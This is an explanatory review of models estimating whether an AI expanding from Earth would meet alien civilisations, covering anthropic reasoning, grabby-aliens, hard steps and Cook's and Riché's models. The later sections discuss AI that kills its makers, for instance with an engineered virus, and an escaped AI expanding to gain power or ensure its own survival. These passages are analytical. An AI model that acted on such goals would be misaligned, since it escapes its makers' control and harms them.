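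Armstrong's theory counts everyone whose decisions match ours, even if they evolved in very different circumstances. If all the inhabitants reason as we do, the second hypothesis has 500,000 matching decisions to the first's 1,000, so it gets 500 times the weight. He added that hypotheses of the first kind are unlikely to begin with, because they need a special reason for life to depend so closely on Earth's details. Even so, a total utilitarian who follows Armstrong's theory may have reason to plan for more varied neighbours than SIA alone would suggest.

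### What an expanding AI would find

Sandberg and colleagues' estimate implies that an AI expanding from Earth would probably meet no one. They conclude that other civilisations are probably extremely far away, and quite possibly out of reach forever. Given that we have seen no sign of aliens, they put the chance that another civilisation exists in the observable universe at between 15 and 61 percent. The 15 percent figure counts the absence of alien settlers as evidence.

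Kipping gives those who accept SSA a reason to doubt that last step. If settlers prevent new observers from arising, observers like us can appear only in the gaps between settled regions. A large enough universe will always have some gaps, however full it is, and everyone in them will see an empty galaxy. Finding our own galaxy empty would then be poor evidence that settlers are rare. The surveys of distant galaxies would still provide some evidence, since we could have seen a large civilisation there even if it hadn't reached us.

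On Finnveden's estimate, the same AI would almost certainly meet somebody, provided that travel between galaxies is possible. Giving the two approaches equal weight puts the chance that others exist in the observable universe at roughly 58 to 81 percent. A total utilitarian who follows evidential decision theory would give even more weight to the crowded universe when deciding what to do. If it contained a thousand times as many decisions matching their own, it would count about ten times as much as the sparse one, even if they gave it only a 1 percent chance.

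## Hanson's model of fast-expanding civilisations

Sandberg and colleagues and Finnveden started from our ignorance about how life begins, whereas Hanson and colleagues start from how early we appeared in the universe's history. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and many stars will shine for trillions of years more. If intelligence is hard to evolve but can arise around most stars, nearly all civilisations should appear much later than ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that fast-expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising. If they are right, an AI that spread from Earth would eventually meet other civilisations in every direction.

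### Why hard steps favour long-lived planets

A hard step is an evolutionary transition so unlikely that its expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of a planet. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea in 1983. He noticed that humans took about 5 billion years to appear and that the Sun would last about 10 billion, although nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution to the life of a star. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so it tends to appear late on the few planets where it evolves. His candidates for hard steps were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development, according to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026).

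Suppose intelligence needs three hard steps in a fixed order, each with an expected wait of 100 billion years, and a planet stays habitable for 5 billion. Each step alone would have about a 5 percent chance of happening in time, so the chance of all three happening in any order would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Only one of the six possible orders works, which lowers the chance to 1 in 48,000. On a planet that stays habitable for 10 billion years, each step would have about a 10 percent chance, and the same calculation gives 1 in 6,000, eight times as high.

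For n hard steps with expected waits of a₁ to aₙ, the chance of finishing within time T is approximately

P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

If there are n steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance. Cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous and because the ages at which people develop cancer fit the power law.

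On the rare planets where every step succeeds, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, however much they differ in difficulty. Each step lasts T/(n + 1) on average, and the time left after the last step has the same average length. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate n, the number of steps. Earth can support complex life for about 5.4 billion years, and some 1.1 billion of those remain, which suggests about four steps. Life seems to have begun roughly 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12 or 13. They settle on six as a cautious middle value, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Carter first proposed one or two steps and later raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

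### Why our date looks early

About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, and the smallest red dwarfs burn their fuel so slowly that they last some 2,000 times as long. Hanson and colleagues calculated what share of civilisations would appear before our date if nothing stopped them. That share depends on the number of hard steps and on how long planets can stay habitable.

| Longest habitable life of a planet | Hard steps | Our place in the order |
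|---|---|---|
| 10 billion years | 6 | Within the first 10.6% |
| 15 billion years | 3 | Within the first 10% |
| 20 billion years | 2 | Within the first 12.4% |
| Over 1 trillion years | 2 or more | Within the first 1% |

Even the top three rows, which exclude most of the life of most stars, place us early. Being in the first tenth could easily be luck, but being in the first hundredth is harder to dismiss that way. With six steps and trillions of years available, we would be far earlier still.

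### Expansion as a deadline

A grabby civilisation expands fast, lasts, visibly changes the space it holds and stops new civilisations arising there. In the model, all such civilisations spread at the same speed until they meet. Red dwarfs will burn for trillions more years, but no new civilisation can evolve once grabby ones have filled the universe. The date humanity appeared therefore needs to be compared only with dates before that point, and among those it is unremarkable.

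The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the power n from Earth's history, as above. They set the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by treating our current date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. If grabby civilisations were much more common, they would have filled the universe before we evolved, and if they were much rarer, we would again be strangely early. This method works even if humanity never expands, just as someone on an unfamiliar planet can judge its gravity from how high they could jump, without jumping.

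The third parameter is speed, which they infer from the fact that we see no such civilisations. In *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens*, Hanson explains why we might not see them even if they hold much of the universe. If one set out a billion years ago at 90 percent of the speed of light, its light would by now have reached everywhere within a billion light years and its ships everywhere within 900 million, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Only observers in the shell between those distances could see it, because closer in, it would have taken over any inhabited world or arrived before observers could evolve. The shell makes up 27 percent of the volume that the light has reached. At half the speed of light, it would make up 87.5 percent, so observers in much more of that volume could see the civilisation.

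Fast expanders also give little warning. If one started a billion light years away and spread at 90 percent of the speed of light, its ships would arrive about 110 million years after the first light from its expansion. Any territory we could see would probably look much larger than the full moon, so astronomers are unlikely to have overlooked one. Hanson and colleagues find that expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit poorly with the fact that we see no such territory, and they conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

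### What the model predicts

Hanson and his colleagues placed possible starting points at random in a simulated space and drew their starting dates from the power law. They then deleted every point that an earlier civilisation would already have reached. In the simulations, grabby civilisations arise about once per million galaxies and hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume by the time a typical new one appears. Each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. An expanding civilisation from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, a range that covers the middle half of the results in two scenarios.

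| | Six hard steps, half the speed of light | Power of 12, three-quarters of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of results | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 million to 880 million years |
| 1 percent chance of a meeting within | 19 million years | 6 million years |

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If there is one civilisation per million galaxies, then at the galaxy density used in Hanson's model, neighbours are about 800 million light years apart. If two neighbours set out toward each other today, each at half the speed of light, they would meet in about 800 million years.

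The largest of these territories would contain only about 0.15 percent of the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. Finnveden's median estimate for Earth's share, around 50 million galaxies, is a little above the top of the range.

The figure of 40 to 50 percent follows largely from the model's assumptions. New civilisations can appear only where space is still empty, and under a steep power law most of them appear while that space is filling up. If our date is typical of their starting dates, the universe must therefore be partly full now, whatever the expansion speed.

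Quiet civilisations, which never expand or never become visible, could be more common than grabby ones. But there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one for us to expect even one other quiet civilisation in our galaxy's history. The ratio would have to exceed ten million for us to expect one active there now, if each lasts a million years. The astronomer Avi Loeb took the first figure to mean that humanity's chance of expanding is below 1 in 10,000. Hanson replied that if our galaxy has had no other civilisations, 10,000 is an upper limit on the ratio, so our chance may be much better.

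### Can red dwarfs host observers?

Our appearance so early in the age of stars is much less surprising if planets around small stars never produce observers. Such planets may lose their atmospheres, be hit by violent flares or keep one side permanently facing their star. Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, tests this idea against two facts, that we live early and that we orbit a Sun-like star although about three-quarters of stars are red dwarfs. He finds these facts about 1,600 times more likely if small stars have no observers than if we are here by luck. If planets can produce observers for only 10 billion years, which he considers geologically reasonable, stars below about a third of the Sun's mass probably have no observers.

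Kipping also tests a universal deadline, of the kind that grabby civilisations would impose, and it does about 70 times worse than the hypothesis about small stars. A deadline can explain why we are early, but not why we orbit a Sun-like star. However, his test leaves out the hard-steps power law, which would make our early appearance more surprising and give a deadline more to explain. There could also be a deadline even if red dwarfs are barren.

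In the table of arrival dates, a limit of 10 billion years and six hard steps would still place us in the first 10.6 percent. A coincidence with odds of about one in ten is only weak evidence that aliens fill half the universe.

Hanson and colleagues answer that people who dismiss red dwarfs as hosts for life assume it must follow a path like Earth's. Ocean worlds seem to be common, and most of the dangers listed above would matter much less under deep water. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson grants that finding ourselves around a star as large as the Sun is modestly surprising.

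Barren red dwarfs do not explain the empty sky either. In a video that Hanson discusses in the same post, Kipping suggested that intelligence may be almost inevitable on a planet like ours, given a few billion years, but that civilisations almost never expand aggressively. Hanson objects that the observable universe has around 10²⁴ stars, so the chance of expanding would have to be absurdly small. He thinks travel between stars looks feasible and that competition should favour those who attempt it. He finds it more plausible that planets like Earth are extremely rare. If he is right, an AI from Earth might meet nobody, whereas if Kipping is right, it might find many civilisations that had not expanded.

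### Were there any hard steps?

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he could think of no good reason why it would have been delayed so long on Earth. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that much of the delay was due to a lack of oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere reached that level for good only about 400 million years ago. Earth has therefore suited humans for just the last 9 percent of its history. Open fires, and so any industry based on burning fuel, need about 88 percent of today's oxygen level.

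Supporters of hard steps point out that several crucial transitions, such as the origin of complex cells, seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest this could have happened even if the transitions weren't hard. The first lineage to make a transition may have occupied the niche and shut out later ones, or changed the environment so that no other lineage could repeat it. For example, life filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began.

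Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without a trace. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired photosynthesis roughly 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants and algae, and biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably think this kind of event had happened only once.

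Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. They accept that the five most popular candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the model predicts, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years. Telescopes that can analyse the atmospheres of distant planets may help settle the matter. If there were no hard steps, oxygen-rich air should be common on older Earth-like planets. If it is rare, either photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen could be a hard step.

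In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each known transition might plausibly have happened in this way. In his answer to Kipping, he makes the more general objection that if the environment set the timetable, it is a coincidence that the delays took up about half of the Sun's life, whereas hard steps explain this well. But one or two hard steps are enough for Carter's argument to explain it, and the model of grabby civilisations works best with several.

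Neither criticism removes the puzzle entirely. If planets around all kinds of stars can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are in the first 1 percent even with a single hard step. Hanson and colleagues say that our date stops looking early only if there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond about 50 billion years. Readers who think both conditions probably hold no longer have the main reason to believe in grabby civilisations.

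Expanding civilisations could still exist even if that reason for expecting them fails, since they can fill the universe without any hard steps in Kipping's 2026 expansion model. In that model, if a given launch rate leaves the universe half full today, a rate ten times higher would leave it 99.9 percent full and a rate ten times lower about 7 percent full. Only a narrow range of launch rates therefore leaves the universe about half full. Hanson and colleagues get a rate in that range by assuming that our date is typical. Without that assumption, an empty sky fits a nearly empty universe just as well as a half-full one.

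### Who counts as an observer?

The argument from earliness depends on which observers we compare ourselves with. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, points out that grabby civilisations might contain far more observers than all the planets where intelligence evolved independently. If they do, and we are a random draw from all observers, we should expect to live in a grabby civilisation. The hypothesis would then replace one unlikely fact, that we don't live around a red dwarf in the far future, with another, that we don't live in a grabby civilisation.

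The natural reply is to count only civilisations that evolved on their own planets, since the model is about when those appear. Barta answers that if we may exclude grabby aliens because we know we are not among them, we may exclude inhabitants of red dwarf systems for the same reason, and then there is no puzzle. The two exclusions differ somewhat, because a theory of when life evolves has to cover red dwarfs but not colonies. Another reply is that grabby territories contain few observers, for instance because mindless machines do the expanding. The researcher Tristan Cook rebuilt the model and found that under SSA it does not predict grabby civilisations in our future. Hanson disputes this finding in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*.

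### If expansion is slow or hard to see

Kipping also complained in his video that no experiment could disprove the existence of aliens who arrive almost as soon as their light does. Loeb doubted that anyone could supply the energy for such speeds or shield a ship against collisions. Hanson replied that the aliens may be millions of years ahead of us, and that his team inferred the high speed from the fact that we see no aliens, rather than assuming it. He also mentioned promising designs for ships that would reach 15 percent of the speed of light, but that is less than half the lowest speed that fits this observation reasonably well.

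If grabby civilisations are hard to see, we can infer little about how fast they expand from the fact that we haven't seen any. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that every expanding civilisation is highly visible. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility and suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders in the sky where the appearance of galaxies changes slightly.

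Slower expansion would hardly change the time until a meeting. The model uses our date to set the rate at which civilisations fill the universe, so if they expand more slowly, they must start closer together. Each territory would be smaller, however, because its volume varies with the cube of the speed. If every civilisation expanded at a tenth of the speed in the original estimates, each would end up with between 100 and 30,000 galaxies.

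## Cook's combined model, and what Riché draws from it

Finnveden's model left out hard steps, while Hanson and colleagues set the number of grabby civilisations by assuming that we appeared at a typical date. In 2022 Tristan Cook combined the two approaches in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. He fed the same assumptions about life and expansion into several theories of what we can infer from our existence, so any difference in the results comes from the theories. The theories give almost completely different answers about whether an AI from Earth would ever meet anyone.

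### What goes into the model

Cook treats eight quantities as unknown and gives each a range.

| Unknown | Range in the main version |
|---|---|
| Number of hard steps | 0 to 20, median 1 |
| Expected wait for each hard step | 1 billion to 10²⁹ years |
| Total time for easier steps | 100 million to 4.5 billion years |
| Chance of passing every one-off barrier | Up to 100% |
| Longest time any planet stays habitable | 5 billion to 20 trillion years, median about 10 billion |
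| Habitability of the early universe compared with now | Almost none to almost equal |
| Share of civilisations that become grabby | 1% to 100% |
| Expansion speed | 1% to 100% of the speed of light, median 50% |

Evolution can attempt a hard step repeatedly, but a planet has only one chance to pass a one-off barrier, such as forming with the right ingredients. Cook's ranges imply a median of about one civilisation per volume the size of the observable universe, if no civilisation prevented another from arising. He chose them partly to match Sandberg and colleagues' estimate. He also ran a "bullish" version with fewer hard steps and a "bearish" one with more.

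He then added the evidence that we appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet about 4.5 billion years old with roughly a billion habitable years left, and that we see no grabby civilisations. In the main version, the last observation alone rules out 26 percent of the starting probability, which was on cases where light from grabby civilisations would have reached every part of the universe by now.

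### Why SIA and SSA give opposite answers

SIA multiplies the probability of each remaining case by the number of civilisations in our position, meaning those with the same date, the same kind of planet and an empty sky. SSA multiplies it by the *fraction* of civilisations in our position. Suppose one universe produces two civilisations, one of them in our position, and another produces 1,000, with 100 in our position. SIA favours the second universe by 100 to one. SSA favours the first by five to one, because half of its civilisations are in our position, compared with a tenth in the second.

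The table gives Cook's results for the chance that we are alone in the observable universe. For anthropic decision theory, the figures are the weight that a decision-maker should give to the possibility that we are alone.

| Approach | Bullish | Main | Bearish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Anthropic decision theory, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSA, leaving out observers inside grabby civilisations | 64% | 85% | 92% |
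| SSA, counting all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| Anthropic decision theory, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

Under SIA, many grabby civilisations are almost certain to exist in our future light cone, which is every place and time that something leaving Earth now could affect. Under SSA, Cook is about 85 percent confident that there are none. Grabby civilisations might also run simulations of civilisations like ours, in which case most observers like us would be simulated. Cook tried several versions of this idea, and SIA and SSA still led to different conclusions.

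The choice of starting ranges matters much less than the choice between SIA and SSA. The SSA estimate differs by 28 percentage points between the bullish and bearish versions, while switching from SSA to SIA in the main version changes the estimate by about 85 points.

### The dispute over long-lived stars

The SSA result also depends on whether planets around stars that outlive the Sun can support advanced life. If they can, and there are several hard steps, a typical civilisation would live on one of these planets. We do not, so SSA favours the view that these planets never produce civilisations.

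Someone certain that these planets *can* support advanced life needs another explanation for our position, and a deadline set by grabby civilisations is one. Cook concludes that this person should expect grabby civilisations in our future light cone, but his figures show a weaker reversal than this suggests. In a run with very broad starting ranges, where the longest-lived planets stayed habitable for at least 30 billion years, the chance that we are alone was still 59 percent. It fell to 40 percent only when he assumed we might have failed to notice grabby civilisations, so that the only evidence he used was that we are not inside one.

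Cook also accused Hanson's team of switching comparison groups. The team estimated the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, then judged our date against civilisations on planets of every lifespan. With only the first group, several hard steps would be plausible, but we would not be especially early. Star formation is winding down, and such planets will produce their last civilisations within about 50 billion years. With all planets included throughout, our living on a short-lived one would be evidence for few hard steps. Cook therefore considers many hard steps incompatible with very long-lived planets.

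Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this repeats his own point that, without a deadline, one has to give up either many hard steps or long-lived planets. He also thought Cook's starting ranges favoured the result. They put the median for the longest habitable life at about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion years. When Cook tried a median of 500 billion, about 60 percent of the final probability was on cases with less than one grabby civilisation per observable-universe volume, which is far too few to impose a deadline.

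Cook conceded that his range for the number of hard steps was naive and that evolutionary evidence might justify expecting more than three. But he argued that a deadline does too little to explain why we live on a short-lived planet. Suppose planets first became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilisations fill the universe at 20 billion. A long-lived planet then has up to 15 billion years to produce a civilisation, three times as long as a planet that lasts 5 billion. With seven hard steps, the long-lived planet is still about 2,200 times as likely to produce one.

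Cook's reply seems right about the arithmetic, since a deadline reduces the advantage of long-lived planets without removing it. Hanson's complaint about the starting ranges is also reasonable, because the SSA figure falls from 85 to 58 percent with the longer median. Evidence about small stars could therefore change the SSA answer considerably. If Kipping is right that stars below about a third of the Sun's mass probably have no observers, that would support Cook's conclusion that we are alone. Under SIA, Kipping's finding would make little difference, because Cook expects many grabby civilisations whether or not planets around small stars are habitable.

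### Contact in two sample worlds

Cook describes two sets of values in detail. The first fits the evidence best among a million random draws, under both SIA and SSA. (Under SSA, being alone is still more likely overall, because the many emptier cases together count for more.) A total utilitarian who follows anthropic decision theory should bet on the second, if what they can achieve is proportional to the resources Earth's civilisation ends up with. In both, planets around long-lived stars produce no advanced life.

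| | Best fit to the evidence | Best bet for a total utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Hard steps | 5, averaging 75 billion years each | 8, averaging 23 billion years each |
| Share of civilisations that become grabby | 2.5% | 90% |
| Grabby civilisations per observable-universe volume | About 7,000 | About 150 |
| Expansion speed, compared with light | 80% | 85% |
| Earth's share of its future light cone, if it expands | 0.1% | 31% |
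| Median time until others are visible from Earth | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |

In the first world, grabby civilisations already hold 22 percent of the universe, and their light has reached 35 percent of it. Observers in about one-sixth of the still-empty space could see one. We see none, and the chance that light from one will reach us in the next century is about one in 20 million. We would almost certainly see others within 4 billion years. Earth's civilisation would be slightly smaller than most, but would still hold 0.1 percent of the affectable universe, or around 20 million galaxies.

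The second world has only about seven grabby civilisations per affectable-universe volume. One from Earth would hold about 6 billion galaxies and be larger than about 80 percent of the others. If its territory were a sphere, it would extend roughly 11 billion light years from Earth, too far for a message from its most distant outposts ever to reach home.

Our civilisation could make contact with another well before anyone on Earth saw it. Suppose the other civilisation starts expanding from 1.5 billion light years away at the same moment as ours, and both expand at 80 percent of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the two frontiers would meet after about 940 million years, but light from the start of the other civilisation's expansion would take 1.5 billion years to reach Earth.

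### A simpler model using SIA

Cook's SIA result agrees with an independent model by Olson and Ord (2022), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*. They do not model individual hard steps. They let civilisations at our stage appear at an unknown rate γ, and give every order of magnitude of γ the same starting probability. A fraction q of these civilisations expands, at speed v. The number in our position is then proportional to

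γ × e^(−γqv³s)

where s is a constant that depends on the history of planet formation. The first factor grows with the number of civilisations, and the second is the share of space that remains empty today.

Averaging over all values of γ leaves a factor of 1/(qv³). SIA therefore divides the starting probability of each value of q by q, and that of each speed by v³. If expansion at 10 percent and at 90 percent of the speed of light started out equally likely, the slower speed would become about 99.9 percent likely, because it leaves room for far more civilisations like ours.

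Failing to see any alien civilisations partly reverses this change. If civilisations expand slowly and are common, astronomers should be able to see some of them. Olson and Ord calculate that if a survey could detect 30 percent of the visible ones and found none, the probability of the slow speed would fall from 99.9 to 73 percent. A perfect survey that found none would return it to 50 percent. They leave open how many such civilisations existing surveys should have detected.

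The formula also estimates the share of space already occupied. Before any survey, every share from zero to 100 percent is equally likely, so the average is one half. If a perfect survey found nothing and civilisations expanded at 80 percent of the speed of light, the average would be about a third. The first of Cook's sample worlds has the same expansion speed and is 22 percent full, so the two models are broadly consistent.

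Surveys that find nothing do not change the estimate of q, however. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that 1 percent or 50 percent of civilisations expand would still end up 98 percent confident in the lower figure. Olson and Ord find this troubling, because extinction is one possible reason for a low q. But an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would count as expansion. A low q is therefore evidence for disasters that leave no expanding successor, or for civilisations that choose not to expand, and not for takeovers by expansionist AI.

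### Conflict, trade and the average utilitarian

In his figures for decision-makers, Cook assumes that civilisations keep whatever they reach first. To see what conflict would change, he imagines that every grabby civilisation in our future light cone fights for all of it. Each wins with a probability proportional to its size, and the winner gets everything it could have reached if it had been alone.

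In the second sample world, Earth's civilisation would have a 31 percent chance of winning about 63 percent of its future light cone. Its expected share would be about 20 percent, compared with 31 percent in peace. In the first world, it would have a 0.1 percent chance of winning about half of its light cone, so its expected share would also be about half of what it would be in peace.

According to Cook, a very high probability of such conflict should lead total utilitarians to bet that they have no neighbours. The losses above seem far too small to justify that bet, since he gives being alone an initial weight of only 0.2 percent. His formula may explain the result. It sets the chance of winning by dividing the volume held by Earth's civilisation by the average share of space that grabby civilisations fill. In a nearly empty universe that average is close to zero, so the "chance" can come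 out far above 100 percent and give empty worlds too much weight. If he did not cap it, conflict should change the total utilitarian's bet much less than he found.

A war might also destroy what the two sides wanted. Cook mentions that a losing side might deliberately trigger false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. In one of his examples, about half of the universe is eventually lost even if only one young civilisation in a thousand triggers such a collapse. He calls this highly speculative.

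Average utilitarians want to raise average welfare across the universe, and they normally have little reason to act as if we have alien neighbours. If there are 100 times as many civilisations like ours, 100 times as many make the same choice, but each controls a share of the total about a hundredth as large. The two effects cancel, so Cook's answer for average utilitarians is close to the SSA one.

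Trade can change this, because an average utilitarian civilisation may be able to trade with others to improve the lives in their territory, sometimes using fewer resources than it would need to create the same welfare at home. In one of Cook's examples, trades in 37 percent of the territory return more than the civilisation puts in, and trades in 14 percent return at least double. In a more generous example, the figures are 90 and 82 percent. If returns are high enough, the civilisation should act as if it has many neighbours, because in a crowded universe it can influence their resources as well as its own.

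Cook presents both calculations as toy examples and does not estimate how likely conflict or trade would be. He thinks his results matter mainly for the design of advanced AI, whose values and commitments may become permanent long before it meets anyone.

### How much would others take in our place?

If Earth never produced a spacefaring civilisation, others might take some of the resources that civilisation would have held. Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, used Cook's and Finnveden's results to estimate what share they would take.

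The answer depends partly on whether one follows causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of one's own act, or evidential decision theory. Riché's figures for evidential decision theory also count the matching choices of our exact copies, but no one else's.

| Decision theory | From Cook's results | From Finnveden's results |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 84% | 64% |
| Causal | At most 50% | At most 1% |

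The evidential figures are higher because a crowded universe contains more copies of us, and so gets more weight. Riché got the 84 percent by measuring areas on one of Cook's published graphs, so it is approximate. Weighting worlds by the number of copies alone, as SIA does, gives 90 percent. The figure falls to 84 percent when he also weights worlds by the resources each copy's civilisation would hold, because civilisations get more resources in emptier worlds.

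For the causal limits, Riché used the probability, before any adjustment for copies, that the affectable universe has room for at least about three spacefaring civilisations. This was about 50 percent with Cook's starting ranges and 1 percent with Finnveden's. The 1 percent is weak evidence of a nearly empty universe, because Finnveden deliberately started by assuming that life is extremely rare. Both limits assume that the causal decision theorist rejects SIA. One who accepts it would believe the universe is crowded and arrive at a high figure without counting anyone else's choices.

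Riché's 64 percent differs from the 70 percent in Finnveden's summary because Riché used the detailed results. Finnveden also uses the detailed results when he discusses preventing extinction. He estimates that if alien civilisations are as valuable as ours, preventing extinction has only 36 percent (100 minus 64) of the value it would have if they were worth nothing. The 70 percent may be a loose rounding or left over from an earlier run.

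These percentages are not the chance of contact. In Finnveden's model, an AI that expands beyond our galaxy is almost certain to meet others, but they would replace only 64 percent of what it held. A total utilitarian who follows Cook's model gives 99.8 percent weight to others existing in the observable universe, but the replacement figure is 84 percent. A single neighbour at the far edge of Earth's territory would make contact certain but might replace very little.

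Replacement matters more for the value of preventing extinction. At a replacement rate of 84 percent, if others would use the resources as well as we would, the long-term loss from Earth never expanding is 16 percent of what it would be in an otherwise empty universe. If they would create only half as much value, the loss is 58 percent of that amount. A takeover by an AI that went on to colonise space would not lead to this replacement, because Earth would still have produced an expanding civilisation.

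Riché considers two adjustments to the replacement rate. Earth should stay habitable for another one or two billion years, so it could produce another intelligent species after humanity died out, which would raise the rate. Other civilisations might arrive late, after some stars had burned out. He guesses that this would waste about 6 percent of the resources, which would lower the rate from 84 to about 79 percent.

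Someone undecided between the two decision theories might average their figures. If they were equally confident in each theory, Cook's results would give a rate of at most 67 percent. Riché argues that the evidential answer should get much more weight, because our choice has far larger consequences if every copy's choice counts too. By this reasoning, even a small credence in evidential decision theory could be enough for its answer to prevail, provided that the two theories measure value on the same scale. Riché acknowledges that the argument is not fully rigorous.

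## Whether other civilisations would be run by AI, and whether meeting them would mean bargaining

Finnveden, Hanson and Cook model the number of civilisations that expand, but not who or what would run them. An AI from Earth might meet living aliens, AIs that serve their makers, AIs that replaced their makers, or mindless machines that only copy themselves. All of these except the mindless machines could make a deal.

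### The case that expanding civilisations are artificial

The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argued in *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (Scientific American, 2023) that biological intelligence is probably a brief phase. Organic brains have chemical and metabolic limits that computers lack. Human technological civilisation is a few thousand years old at most, and machines may overtake people within another century or two, then keep developing for billions of years. If the biological phase lasts 10,000 years and the machine phase a billion, a civilisation encountered at a random moment would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of still being biological.

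Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, reached a similar conclusion by assuming that any civilisation able to improve its intelligence will do so. The astronomer Seth Shostak told Motherboard that any signal we pick up must come from a civilisation at least as advanced as ours, and that most such civilisations are probably thousands to millions of years older. Radio came into use on Earth little more than a century before today's AI, so these older civilisations would have had plenty of time to build AI too.

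The argument is stronger for civilisations that cross between galaxies. At 80 percent of the speed of light, a trip from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take about three million years. The philosopher Susan Schneider points out in Nautilus that an AI is easy to copy and back up, and can survive conditions that are hard for biological life, including interstellar travel. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* adds that machine probes can be small, lie dormant for long periods and fail in large numbers without ruining the project. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1 percent of the speed of light takes about as much energy as sunlight delivers to one square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. Reaching 80 percent would take about 14 years of that sunlight, even with no losses.

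It is less clear whose goals the machines would serve. A probe could carry genomes or embryos and raise living settlers on arrival, and an AI might still pursue its makers' goals. But its makers could not supervise it from so far away. An outpost in Andromeda that asked the Milky Way for instructions would wait five million years for an answer. Whoever negotiated at a distant border would therefore have to decide alone, and would probably be an AI even if living beings still ruled at home.

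Rees and Livio say flatly that the entities we might detect will not be biological, but they give no probability. They also don't say how often AIs would replace their makers against the makers' wishes. If this happens often, fewer expanding civilisations would share our values, which weakens Forethought's hope that some aliens will.

### Could AI explain the silent sky?

AI might instead destroy most civilisations before they expand. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposes that AI is the "Great Filter", a barrier that stops nearly all civilisations from lasting and spreading. Garrett expects AI to develop much faster than settlements on other planets, so one disaster could end a civilisation while it is still confined to one planet. AI weapons might escalate a conflict into nuclear war, or a superintelligence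 might kill its makers with an engineered virus.

Garrett compares the progress of AI and spaceflight on Earth and infers that civilisations stay detectable for only 100 to 200 years. He puts the product of the other factors in the Drake equation at 0.01 a year, using optimistic values for the biological ones, so the galaxy would contain one or two detectable civilisations at a time. He doesn't estimate the probability that AI destroys a civilisation.

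The main difficulty is that an AI that killed its makers could expand in their place. Garrett himself says that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well adapted to space. *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, a forum essay replying to Rees and Livio, concludes that AI is a poor filter unless, every time, it also destroys itself or declines to expand.

It is demanding to require that every civilisation that builds advanced AI ends without launching probes. In Kipping's model, probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had launched any. That is one star in 100 quadrillion, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). Suppose one star in a billion produces a civilisation that builds advanced AI. For half the universe to remain empty, all but about one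 in 100 million of those civilisations would have to end without launching any probes. Kipping cites the objection that explanations requiring every civilisation to behave alike are highly dubious.

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, another forum essay, turns this into an argument for optimism. If AI usually destroyed civilisations, we should see what those AIs built, unless they stop growing before they become visible. The argument works only if other civilisations have reached our stage. If life is as rare as Sandberg and colleagues think it may be, there would be no alien AIs to see, however dangerous AI is. We would also see none if AI-driven wars destroyed both the civilisations and their machines.

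### Would an AI from Earth leave home?

One reason to expect an escaped AI to expand is that power and resources are useful for most goals. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, however, describes a contrary argument by the astronomer Sergey Popov. He argues that civilisations may increasingly leave their decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see little point in settling the galaxy for prestige or romance. The paper responds that an AI could have other reasons to expand, such as spreading its risks, making scientific observations or preserving knowledge. Whether a rational AI would expand therefore depends on its goals.

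| Goal | Would the AI expand? |
|---|---|
| As much of something as possible | Yes, because every galaxy adds to the total |
| Its own survival | Probably, at least far enough to keep backups elsewhere |
| A limited task on Earth | Only if it feared interference from space |
| Results soon | Not to other galaxies, which are millions of years away |
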